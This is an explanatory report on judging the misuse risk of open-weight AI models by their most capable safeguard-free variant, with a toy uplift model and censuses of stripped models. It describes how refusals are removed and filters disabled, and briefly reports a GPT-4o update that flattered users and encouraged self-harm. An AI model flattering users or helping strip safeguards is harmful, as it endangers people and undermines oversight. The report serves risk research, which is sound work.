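# Judging the misuse risk of open-weight AI models by their most capable safeguard-free variant

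## What does it mean to judge open models by their worst variant?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. People can use a closed model only through an interface, such as a chatbot, that its developer or a host controls. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight models, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues prefer "open-weight" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

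Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to say how dangerous the model is. A closed model exists only in the versions its developer runs, and a tester can examine those. Other people soon make many versions of an open-weight model, and some of those versions will help with things the original refuses. A tester therefore has to decide which version to measure. One option is the most capable version without working safeguards, on the grounds that someone planning serious harm would choose it. Critics can reply that most people never use such a version, or that even this version adds little to what malicious people already have.

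### How one release becomes many models

The base release is the original model that a developer publishes. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations can produce one. Modifying a base release is far cheaper, and the result is called a derivative, or variant. The annotation guide in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as a derivative if it is made from another model's weights by further training, compression or merging, but not if it copies only the architecture.

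Fine-tuning trains a single parent model further on additional data, for instance to adapt it to legal drafting or a minority language. Merging combines several parents, usually by averaging their parameters (*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, 2025). Compression mostly means quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging and quantization are both common. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), a study of the public repository Hugging Face, found that quantized copies make up a large share of the language models there and that merged language models are often more popular than their parents.

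*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from a language model in IBM's Granite 3.1 series and holds 146 derivatives. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, yet the tree spanned five generations at the time of the snapshot. The trees include only models that people upload and document. Because they miss models that people modify and keep private, the model population (all the base releases and derivatives in circulation at a given time) is larger than any public count.

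### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with harm. Developers put some safeguards into the weights themselves, by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. They build others around the model, such as filters that screen requests and replies, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers stack these layers, none of which is reliable alone, so that one can catch what another misses. By developers' own figures, attackers given ten attempts with specially written inputs still succeeded about half the time.

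The outer layers work because a closed model runs on the company's servers. One filter can check each request before it reaches the model, and another can check the reply. The company can also log both under the user's account and later close that account. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own hardware, so the company has no requests to log and no account to close. The filters are separate programs, which the user can leave out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still think it worthwhile to publish filters alongside open weights, since well-meaning users may want them, but they call such filters trivial to disable. A firm that hosts an open-weight model can also filter and monitor requests, but only those from its own customers.

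Trained-in refusals come with the weights, but people who hold the weights can remove them. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, resists prompts designed to get round its refusals. CAISI noted that whatever the score, people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

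Closed models also have weaknesses. Some companies let customers fine-tune them through an interface, which can override their refusals. But these companies can still notice the abuse and withdraw access, an option they would give up by publishing the weights.

### What a derivative keeps and what it can lose

The basic argument for judging an open model by its worst variant is that a derivative usually keeps the original's abilities but may lose its safeguards.

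Abilities persist because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the long first phase of training, as Casper and colleagues explain, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Someone who modifies a base release gets this knowledge without having to repeat the training. Refusals are added later and are easier to remove, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can erode them unintentionally. Two models from the same family can therefore be equally able but differ widely in effective misuse capability, meaning the harmful help a variant gives in practice with whatever safeguards it still has.

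A copy without safeguards may be somewhat weaker than its parent, because compression can reduce a model's accuracy and heavy training on one subject can make it worse at others. The size of the loss has to be measured. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family tree resemble one another, but they compared traits such as licences, languages and documentation, not what the models can do. A derivative also can't inherit an ability that its base release never had, which is why some developers filter hazardous material out of the training data.

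The asymmetry is a lasting problem because nobody can undo a release. A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but once weights are public, Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. They regard takedowns by platforms such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but motivated people can still get a model if somebody has stored it or posted it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in open models. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of open weights can only offer an update and hope that people adopt it.

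Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face.

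Removing safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, sort potential users into four tiers, from ordinary users who never alter weights to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the tiers matter less than what passes between them, because a professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They also say that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups. These claims are compatible but limit each other, since ordinary users can use a stripped model only if they can afford to run it, on a home computer or on rented machines.

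### The dispute in 2026

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research. Technology companies responded with an open letter on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many more people find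 and fix weaknesses.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that he opposed a ban on open-weight models, but that they may carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, arguing that a biological attack could come together quickly while a defence takes years. He wanted to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and use the results to judge whether open models pose an added risk.

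The next dispute was over GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues present its release as an example of caution because vetted security partners examined the model before Z.ai published the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model's safeguards were lax and that it significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though it is also useful to defenders. Both accounts come from interested parties. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, and Fasano and colleagues published their analysis at Anthropic, a competitor. They can still both be accurate, because a careful release schedule doesn't restrict how people use copies of the model afterwards.

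### Three positions

One position is that an open model's misuse risk depends on its worst variant, the most capable one in the population without working safeguards. Tse and colleagues put this most directly, writing that an assessment has to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. Casper and colleagues reason similarly when they call for tests that modify a model before judging it, as do Bengio and colleagues when they say that the usual tests for closed models are not enough for open ones. Their concern is a determined actor who will spend effort, money or skill to get the best tool for harm. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

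The "worst variant" can mean either the worst one somebody has already made or the worst one a capable group could make. Tse and colleagues use the second meaning when they write about what a well-resourced actor could extract. Before a release no derivatives exist, so a developer can only estimate what others could make. Years later, the strongest variant in circulation may still fall short of that estimate if nobody has put in the work to build a stronger one.

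An alternative is to judge risk by the typical variant. Suppose that a base release has 200 derivatives, of which 195 refuse harmful requests as the original did and five have no safeguards. Someone who judges by the typical variant would conclude that the family's safeguards mostly hold, while someone who judges by the worst would ask how capable the most capable of the five is. The typical-variant view has no standard statement, but in the 2026 report Bengio and colleagues offer reasoning that supports it when they observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. This reasoning fits opportunistic actors, who misuse whatever tool is easiest to reach. Bengio and colleagues do not adopt the view, and in the same sentence they name highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. The argument is also weaker if copies without safeguards are as easy to find as the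 originals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of such text models.

The remaining position is to set aside the choice of variant and measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond a stated baseline of existing tools and information. On this view, if an open model trails the best closed models, malicious people already have something as good and gain little uplift (improvement in their ability to cause harm). Tse and colleagues accept the conditional claim that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

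Sceptics have applied similar reasoning to the 2026 models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the threat may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 fell well short of the strongest closed models in a joint American and British test of cyber skills. But the closed models ran with their safeguards off, so the test doesn't show whether a criminal could already get the same help from a closed model with its safeguards on. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports another argument, by the writer Nathan Lambert, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights were released. This is weak evidence, because a month is a short time and the developer has no record of private use that could link an attack to the model.

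The worst variant may be the right one to measure even if it adds little risk beyond that of existing models, and the framework by Tse and colleagues allows for this. They ask developers to simulate hostile modification and to compare the model with what is already available, and they would allow the release of models well below the frontier after lighter checks. Bengio and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison alone, because a long series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each adds only a little to the one before it.

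## When does the most capable variant set the risk, and when does the average?

A simple example with invented numbers makes it easier to see where the people in this dispute disagree. It rates misuse ability on a single scale from 0 to 100, though real abilities don't fit on one.

Give each variant i an ability c_i at some harmful task and a safeguard strength s_i, from 0 for no working safeguards to 1 for safeguards that always hold. The variant's effective misuse capability is

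e_i = c_i(1 − s_i)

so a brilliant model that refuses every harmful request scores zero, as does an incompetent one that refuses nothing. Write b_j for actor j's baseline, which includes the person's own skills as well as the other tools available. If the actor takes the best variant within reach, the uplift is

u_j = max(0, max e_i − b_j)

where the inner maximum covers only the variants that actor j can find and run. The outer maximum keeps uplift from falling below zero, because someone who already has a better tool can ignore the population.

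The worst-variant claim is about max e_i, which a single variant can set. The reply that lagging open models add little is about the baseline b_j, since a baseline close to that maximum leaves almost no uplift. Someone who accepts both claims still has to find out how large each term is. The average variant isn't in the formula because a person who can choose among tools has no reason to use a typical one.

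### A population of a thousand variants

Suppose 990 of 1,000 variants have c = 60 and s = 0.9, which gives e = 6. Nine weaker variants have c = 40 and no safeguards, so e = 40. The last variant has c = 70 and no safeguards, perhaps because somebody trained it further on the harmful task, so e = 70. The mean effective capability is (990 × 6 + 9 × 40 + 70) / 1,000 = 6.37, and the maximum is 70.

If developers raise the safeguard strength of the 990 from 0.9 to 0.95, the mean drops to 3.40, so risk measured by the average almost halves. The maximum stays at 70, so an actor with a baseline of 30 still gains 40 points and one with a baseline of 65 gains 5.

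| Population | Mean e | Maximum e | Uplift if b = 30 | Uplift if b = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6.37 | 70 | 40 | 5 |
| Safeguards of the 990 raised to 0.95 | 3.40 | 70 | 40 | 5 |
| Best variant gone | 6.31 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| All ten variants without safeguards gone | 6.00 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the best variant barely changes the mean but cuts the less capable actor's uplift from 40 to 10. The last two rows are optimistic, though, because they hold only if every copy disappears and nobody makes a replacement. A person who can strip the safeguards from one of the 990 gets a variant with e close to 60, and still gains about 30 points over a baseline of 30. For skilled groups, the inner maximum has to include the variants they could make as well as those they could download.

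Multiplying by (1 − s) also overstates how much leaky safeguards reduce risk. Suppose s = 0.9 means that a variant refuses nine attempts in ten. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. Bengio and colleagues reported that attacks on developers' own defences succeed about half the time within ten attempts, which on the same assumption corresponds to refusing about 93% of attempts. So the 990 variants should score higher than 6 when the actor is patient. A variant that still has some safeguards may even have the highest e. With c = 90 and s = 0.2, it would score 72.

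### When the best variant is out of reach

Judging risk by the most capable variant assumes that people can copy variants freely, find the most capable ones and afford the hardware to run them, and that those who would misuse the model will bother to look. Where one of these assumptions fails, some actors end up with a less capable variant.

Of the four conditions, copying is the most likely to hold, because one upload of the weights can serve any number of people. But a team that removes a model's safeguards might keep its version private, to deny rivals the benefit or to avoid attention. The maximum capability would then be 70 for the team and 40 for everyone else. Fewer people would have the most capable variant, but those people could be the most dangerous ones.

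People looking for a good variant read labels, follow recommendations and share links, so they do much better than they would by searching at random. Someone who tried ten of the 1,000 variants at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any variant without safeguards and a 1% chance of finding the best. Judging a variant is harder than finding one. Anyone can see whether a model refuses, but a novice can't easily tell a correct laboratory protocol from a confidently worded but wrong one, and might stop at a popular variant with e = 40. A hacker, however, can run the code a model writes and see whether it works. Finding a good variant is therefore less of a barrier to cyber misuse than to biological misuse.

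Hardware matters most for the largest models. A person whose computer can run only the nine weaker variants gets 10 points of uplift over a baseline of 30, while someone with better equipment gets 40 points of uplift. Renting machines or compressing the model narrows this gap.

The most capable variant sets the risk only if actors want the best tool enough to look for it. A person who acts on impulse will probably use whatever is already installed. If most people choose that way, the capability they get is close to the average across variants, weighted by how often people use each one.

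Because these barriers stop different people, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of release decisions, recommends that developers estimate how likely each class of actor is to have access with and without a release.

### Describing the actor

Both b_j and the set of variants within reach depend on the person, so a developer can't estimate uplift without specifying the person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes six attributes for describing that person, each with four or five tiers. The right-hand column of the table below links the attributes to the formula and is not part of Zhang's taxonomy.

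| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts models through existing interfaces | Expands what the field thinks possible | Reach |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Baseline |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members | Both |
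| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Both |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Reach |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Reach |

Zhang bases the financial tiers on what past attackers spent. In an earlier analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Zhang puts the purchase of a computing cluster for fine-tuning in the next tier up, from $50,000 to $1 million. Most of those plotters could not have bought such a cluster, though they might have rented one. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers let them process more text. Processing more text costs more money, so a variant's c_i depends partly on the user's budget.

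Time is a weaker constraint on finding a better model. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about four in five involved more than ten days of planning, which is ample time to look for one. None of these figures come from cases of AI misuse, and Zhang treats the timing data as a rough proxy.

Two invented profiles show why "moderately capable actor" is too vague. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone with access to a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and plans for one to six months. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, some skill at building tools around AI models, little knowledge of its targets and a week at most. In the formula, the researcher has a high baseline but a narrow reach. If the researcher has b = 65 and can run only variants with e = 40, the population adds nothing to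 what the researcher can already do. The group has a low baseline and a wide reach, so if it has b = 30 and can run the best variant, it gains 40.

A finding of zero uplift for the researcher would be misleading if it covered only knowledge. Zhang expects AI to add little to the researcher's knowledge but thinks it could still help with planning, and recommends testing for that with participants who have real expertise. The baseline therefore has to be set separately for each task. Zhang's profile of the researcher is also inconsistent, because it describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots but assigns a tier of technical skill that means deploying and controlling one's own models. This matters for open-weight models because only someone with that level of skill could run a variant without help.

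Developers often describe the actor even more vaguely. Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a coding company, described a computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions. Two companies can therefore both report small marginal risk while measuring it from different baselines. The taxonomy would make such differences visible but would not show which baseline is right. Zhang checked it for coherence and coverage but did not test whether its tiers predict who succeeds in causing harm.

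### Which harms follow the maximum

Whether the most capable variant or the average sets the risk depends on how harm grows with capability. For example, 100 people who misuse models might include 95 opportunistic actors using a variant with e = 6 and 5 determined actors using the one with e = 70.

If harm is proportional to capability, the opportunistic actors cause 570 units of harm and the other actors cause 350. Raising safeguards to 0.95 then halves the harm from opportunistic actors to 285 and cuts the total by almost a third, from 920 to 635. The same change had no effect on the maximum in the earlier example.

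If the harm requires a capability of at least 50, the opportunistic actors add nothing to the risk, which comes entirely from the five determined actors. Better safeguards on ordinary variants therefore don't reduce it.

Many harms fall somewhere between these cases. If harm rises with a power of capability, the determined actors cause more total harm than the opportunistic ones once the exponent passes about 1.2. At an exponent of 2, they cause seven times as much. The opportunistic actors' lead in the proportional case also depends on ignoring what people could do without the model. Subtracting a baseline of just 5 from each person's capability reduces the opportunistic total to 95, against 325 for the determined actors.

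Even for proportional harm, the right average is over users, not variants. Mean capability across the population of 1,000 variants was 6.37, but the mean across these 100 people is 9.2, because 5% of them use a variant that makes up only 0.1% of the population. Multiplying 9.2 by the number of people gives the total of 920. Estimating this kind of harm therefore requires knowing which variants people run, which a count of variants doesn't show.

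This use-weighted average works best for harms that depend on volume. Spam, routine scams and crude fake images need little ability, and each additional user adds to the total, so the default behaviour of popular variants matters a good deal. Tse and colleagues note that people running open-weight models locally can remove the markers that identify generated content, which makes large volumes of phishing messages and deepfakes harder to detect.

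For biological weapons, the most capable variant sets the risk. A model that helps with the easy steps but fails at the hard ones may give a would-be attacker nothing usable, and one successful attack could outweigh a great many petty offences. The variant that matters is the most capable one available to someone who also has the materials, a place to work and the necessary practical skill. Capability above the threshold is necessary for such an attack but far from sufficient.

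In cyberattacks, the risk depends on both the most capable variant and the average one. Attackers need little capability to break into a neglected home router and much more to break into a well-defended bank. Improvements in the most capable variant put more targets within reach, while wide use of mediocre variants increases the number of attacks on the easy ones. A single figure for cyber risk would hide one of these effects.

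### Why more variants raise the maximum

As the number of variants grows, their average ability need not change, but the expected ability of the best one rises. Suppose that the abilities of variants without safeguards are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected ability is 60 for a single variant, about 68 for the best of ten, about 73 for the best of 100 and about 76 for the best of 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

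The same logic applies to a danger threshold. If each variant independently has probability p of crossing it, the probability that at least one of n variants crosses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, this is about 10% for 100 variants and 63% for 1,000.

Real variants are not independent, because most descend from a few base releases and keep most of what those models learned. Suppose that 90% of the variance in ability comes from the shared base and only 10% from later modifications. The expected best of 1,000 variants is then about 65, roughly the same as the expected best of four unrelated models. Exact copies do not raise the maximum, but a new base release that is ten points stronger raises every variant built on it by ten points. The number of derivatives on a public repository is therefore a poor guide to how fast the maximum is rising.

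Sharing a base model limits how much variants differ in ability, but it also makes their safeguards more likely to fail together. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few base models, unresolved flaws in those models cause correlated failures across all the applications. A method that strips the refusals from one variant will probably also work on others built from the same base.

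Random draws also poorly describe what skilled people do. Someone who wants a dangerous variant will choose the strongest base model available and train it for the task. The base model and that person's skill then determine how capable the most capable variant is, and the number of variants hardly matters.

### Best shots and weakest links

Economists have studied similar problems with public goods, which are shared benefits such as flood protection. The amount available to everyone, X, is often the sum of individual contributions, x_i, but it can also be the smallest or the largest contribution. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link case as X = min x_i and the best-shot case as X = max x_i. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city's defences. A single wall is only as good as its lowest point, but if a city has several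 walls and only the highest matters, the others are redundant.

Misuse capability looks like a best-shot good, except that it is harmful. The strongest variant sets the level for everyone who can reach it, and weaker variants add nothing, however many there are. Protection against misuse looks like a weakest-link good, because it fails if a single capable variant lacks safeguards.

The comparison is less reliable about motives. In a best-shot problem, people have a strong reason to leave the work to somebody else. In a weakest-link problem, they have a reason to match one another, because effort above the minimum is wasted. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on volunteers and found, as the theory predicts, that free riding was greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule.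 Neither incentive does much to reduce the risk from open-weight models. Free riding would mean fewer people stripping safeguards, but one person is enough to produce a stripped model, and the thousands of such models that Casper and colleagues report suggest that many people do it anyway for their own reasons. People match one another's effort only when they all want the shared protection to hold, and someone who deliberately removes safeguards doesn't want that.

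Varian also shows that when effort is harder for some people than for others, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard. When everyone is identical, the number of people makes no difference. This parallels the effect of a shared base, because adding variants raises the maximum only if they differ from one another.

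*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest in which the attacking group's strength is its best member's effort and the defending group's strength is its weakest member's. At equilibrium, only one attacker works, while every defender has to work equally hard. If both groups value winning equally, each has an even chance of winning, and every active player spends a quarter of the prize's value. Ten defenders therefore spend ten times as much in total as the attackers for the same chance of winning. The analysis assumes that defenders can keep defending, as a company can with its own network or a closed model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to build its defenses before release.

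In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the same categories to safety work. They treat a breakthrough in making models robust as a possible best shot, since one group could discover it for everyone, and unsafe development anywhere as a weakest link. The two interact in open-weight models, because even if one laboratory invented refusals that nobody could remove, determined actors would use the most capable base model released without them.

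None of these models has a term for the baseline, meaning what an actor already has. A public good is worth having whatever people already own, but the most capable variant adds nothing for an actor who has something better. Best-shot reasoning therefore explains why the most capable variant matters, but not whether it is capable enough to make a difference.

### The unilateralist's curse

A similar rule applies to decisions about whether to release something. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each agent estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The highest estimate therefore determines whether anyone acts, even if the average estimate is close to the truth.

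If a step is harmful and each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same expression gives the chance that at least one variant crosses a threshold. In one example p is about 16%, so the chance is about half with four agents and would be 97% with twenty.

One of their historical cases is especially similar to releasing model weights. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, expecting a few animals to do little harm. The rabbits multiplied, and nobody could remove them.

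The analogy fits a developer deciding whether to publish a base model, or an enthusiast who shares a copy with the safeguards removed, believing that free access does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse when an action is irreversible, as both of these are. The analogy does not fit malicious users, who are not mistaken about the common good. Developers' errors are also not independent, because companies read the same research and watch the same rivals. Shared errors weaken the effect of large numbers, just as a shared base model does. Developers can also profit from a release, whereas the agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model have no selfish motives.

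These differences determine where the proposed remedy could work. Bostrom and colleagues advise each agent to become less willing to act alone, such as by deferring to a majority vote or demanding a larger expected benefit. In one version of their model, the estimated benefit needed to justify acting rises from 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two agents to 1 with four. A group of developers could adopt such a rule for base releases, but it would not stop someone who wants to cause harm from using a derivative they already have.

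Critics have questioned how general the unilateralist's curse is. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw of agents in general, and Bostrom and colleagues show that sufficiently rational agents could correct for it without communicating. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial, and cites the original paper's admission that history may not favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority in the past.

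The criticism is partly right about base releases, many of which have plainly been useful. When a step is beneficial, it helps to have more agents who could take it, because somebody will act even if others are too cautious. The curse therefore can't show that a given release is a mistake, but it does give a developer reason to doubt the decision to release when several rivals with comparable models have all kept their weights private for safety reasons.

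## How many variants without safeguards exist, and which ones get used?

Public websites host many stripped models, meaning variants whose makers have removed the safeguards. Three research teams have counted them, with totals ranging from about 8,600 to 12,400. Most entries in the two larger counts are compressed copies of other stripped models, and a large share of stripped models are small enough to run on a home computer. The counts don't measure how capable the best stripped model is, and evidence about who uses these models is even more limited.

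### Three counts

The most recent census is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched the site for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and reject false matches, which made up 30%. That left 12,360 entries: 3,471 originals (models whose makers deliberately altered their safety behaviour), 8,164 compressed copies that only repackage someone else's stripped model, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. Nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

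*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a simpler method and found 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. It searched for 18 terms, then applied rules to discard entries that were not text-generating models. It did not check whether each model lacked safeguards, although search terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock" could easily appear in the description of a model with safeguards.

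Sokhansanj tested a sample of 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. This is evidence about safeguard strength (s in the previous section's formula), not ability (c), because vague answers counted as compliance and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Some requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. The sample favoured large and recent models, so 80% is not an estimate for all modified models.

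10a Labs quotes a lower compliance rate, 74.1%, from Sokhansanj's preprint. The published version used a different model to grade the answers. In Sokhansanj's test on 300 responses, the preprint's grader agreed with human judgement about compliance 89% of the time, and the published version's grader agreed 99.7% of the time.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a neural network to identify models without safeguards, using each model's description and its links to the models and datasets it came from. They trained it on 2,436 labelled models, half of them without safeguards. The network was right on 99% of the labelled examples, compared with 74% for a keyword search, and it flagged 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as lacking safeguards. They also put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the flagged models and to 22 models with safeguards. The flagged models answered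 69% without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for the models with safeguards, though many models advertised as unrestricted still refuse fairly often.

### Why the totals differ

| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | Up to September 2025 | Up to July 2025 |
| Test for inclusion | GPT-5 judged that somebody had removed safeguards | Matching keyword | Network predicted that safeguards were absent |
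| Total entries | 12,360 | 8,608 | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | About 4,100 | 8,647 |

The counts differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Lin and colleagues include early base releases that never had safeguards, whereas 10a Labs counts only models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. The studies also cover different periods, and only 10a Labs' extends into the surge of late 2025. False matches probably inflate Sokhansanj's total. If 30% of those entries were false, as 10a Labs found among its own candidates, about 6,000 would remain, though the two searches used different terms.

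Copies account for much of the rest. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total drops to about 2,950, Sokhansanj's to about 4,500, and 10a Labs' to about 4,000 originals and merges. These totals are close partly by luck, since they cover different periods and use different definitions, but "a few thousand" is a better estimate than "more than ten thousand" of the number of distinct stripped models public by early 2026.

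The number of variants without safeguards has been growing quickly. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. It attributes the jump to a free tool that automated the removal of safeguards and accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after the jump, people were still publishing about 155 a month without the tool, well above the old rate, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. But the tool may also have produced some of the models whose makers don't state their method, which are about a fifth of all originals. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose safeguards had been removed by one method, up from about 600 in 2024.

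Producing stripped models faster does little to raise the capability of the best one while the base models stay the same, but it increases the chance that somebody will strip any given release. People also switch to new base models as they become popular. Sokhansanj found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the source of 17% of stripped models before March 2025 and 32% afterward, while the share from Meta's Llama fell from 66% to 45%.

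### What the counts miss

All three censuses depend on what people write about their models. Lin and colleagues could use their network to identify an unlabelled model from its relatives, but even they found most of their candidates by searching for terms such as "uncensored". A model with its safeguards removed may not appear in any of the searches if it was uploaded under a bland name.

The censuses also cover only Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other hosting sites and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. That search could not find models that exist only on the other sites. The censuses also cannot include copies that people keep on their own machines or pass to one another directly.

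These gaps matter more for the estimate of maximum capability than for the count of variants. Missing one very capable private model could make that estimate far too low, even though missing 500 small models would barely change the overall findings.

### Why copies outlast the originals

There are 8,164 compressed copies and 3,471 originals, an average of 2.4 copies per original. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two. 10a Labs doesn't report how many originals have no copies.

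Most accounts that make stripped models don't also repackage them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) had published a single stripped model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest made 36%, using a partly automated system that takes public requests. The owner of one of the other two accounts claims to belong to the same team as the largest, so two groups may have made about half of the compressed copies.

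This arrangement makes stripped models hard to withdraw. If a site removes the original, repackaged versions remain under other people's accounts, in other file formats and in other libraries. One such library belongs to Ollama, a program that downloads a model and runs it on the user's computer with a single command. The earlier example in which the best variant disappears is therefore unrealistic for any model that others have repackaged.

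The second-largest redistributor had published 936 compressed copies, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so the effect of losing the account is unclear. Popular models had probably spread already, while obscure ones may have become hard to find.

### Most stripped models are small

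In 10a Labs' census, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sokhansanj found similar clustering, with about 1,750 models, a fifth of the total, at roughly 8.1 billion parameters. The most common storage size was 15.8 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about fifteen times as many parameters as the 8.1-billion-parameter models.

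Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, because a new small model can outperform an old large one. But within a generation, larger models are generally more capable, so the typical stripped model is well below the best. Larger models are not necessarily harder to strip. Sokhansanj's sample, which included models of up to 70 billion parameters, showed no systematic relationship between size and compliance. Someone with enough hardware can therefore use a larger model without getting more refusals.

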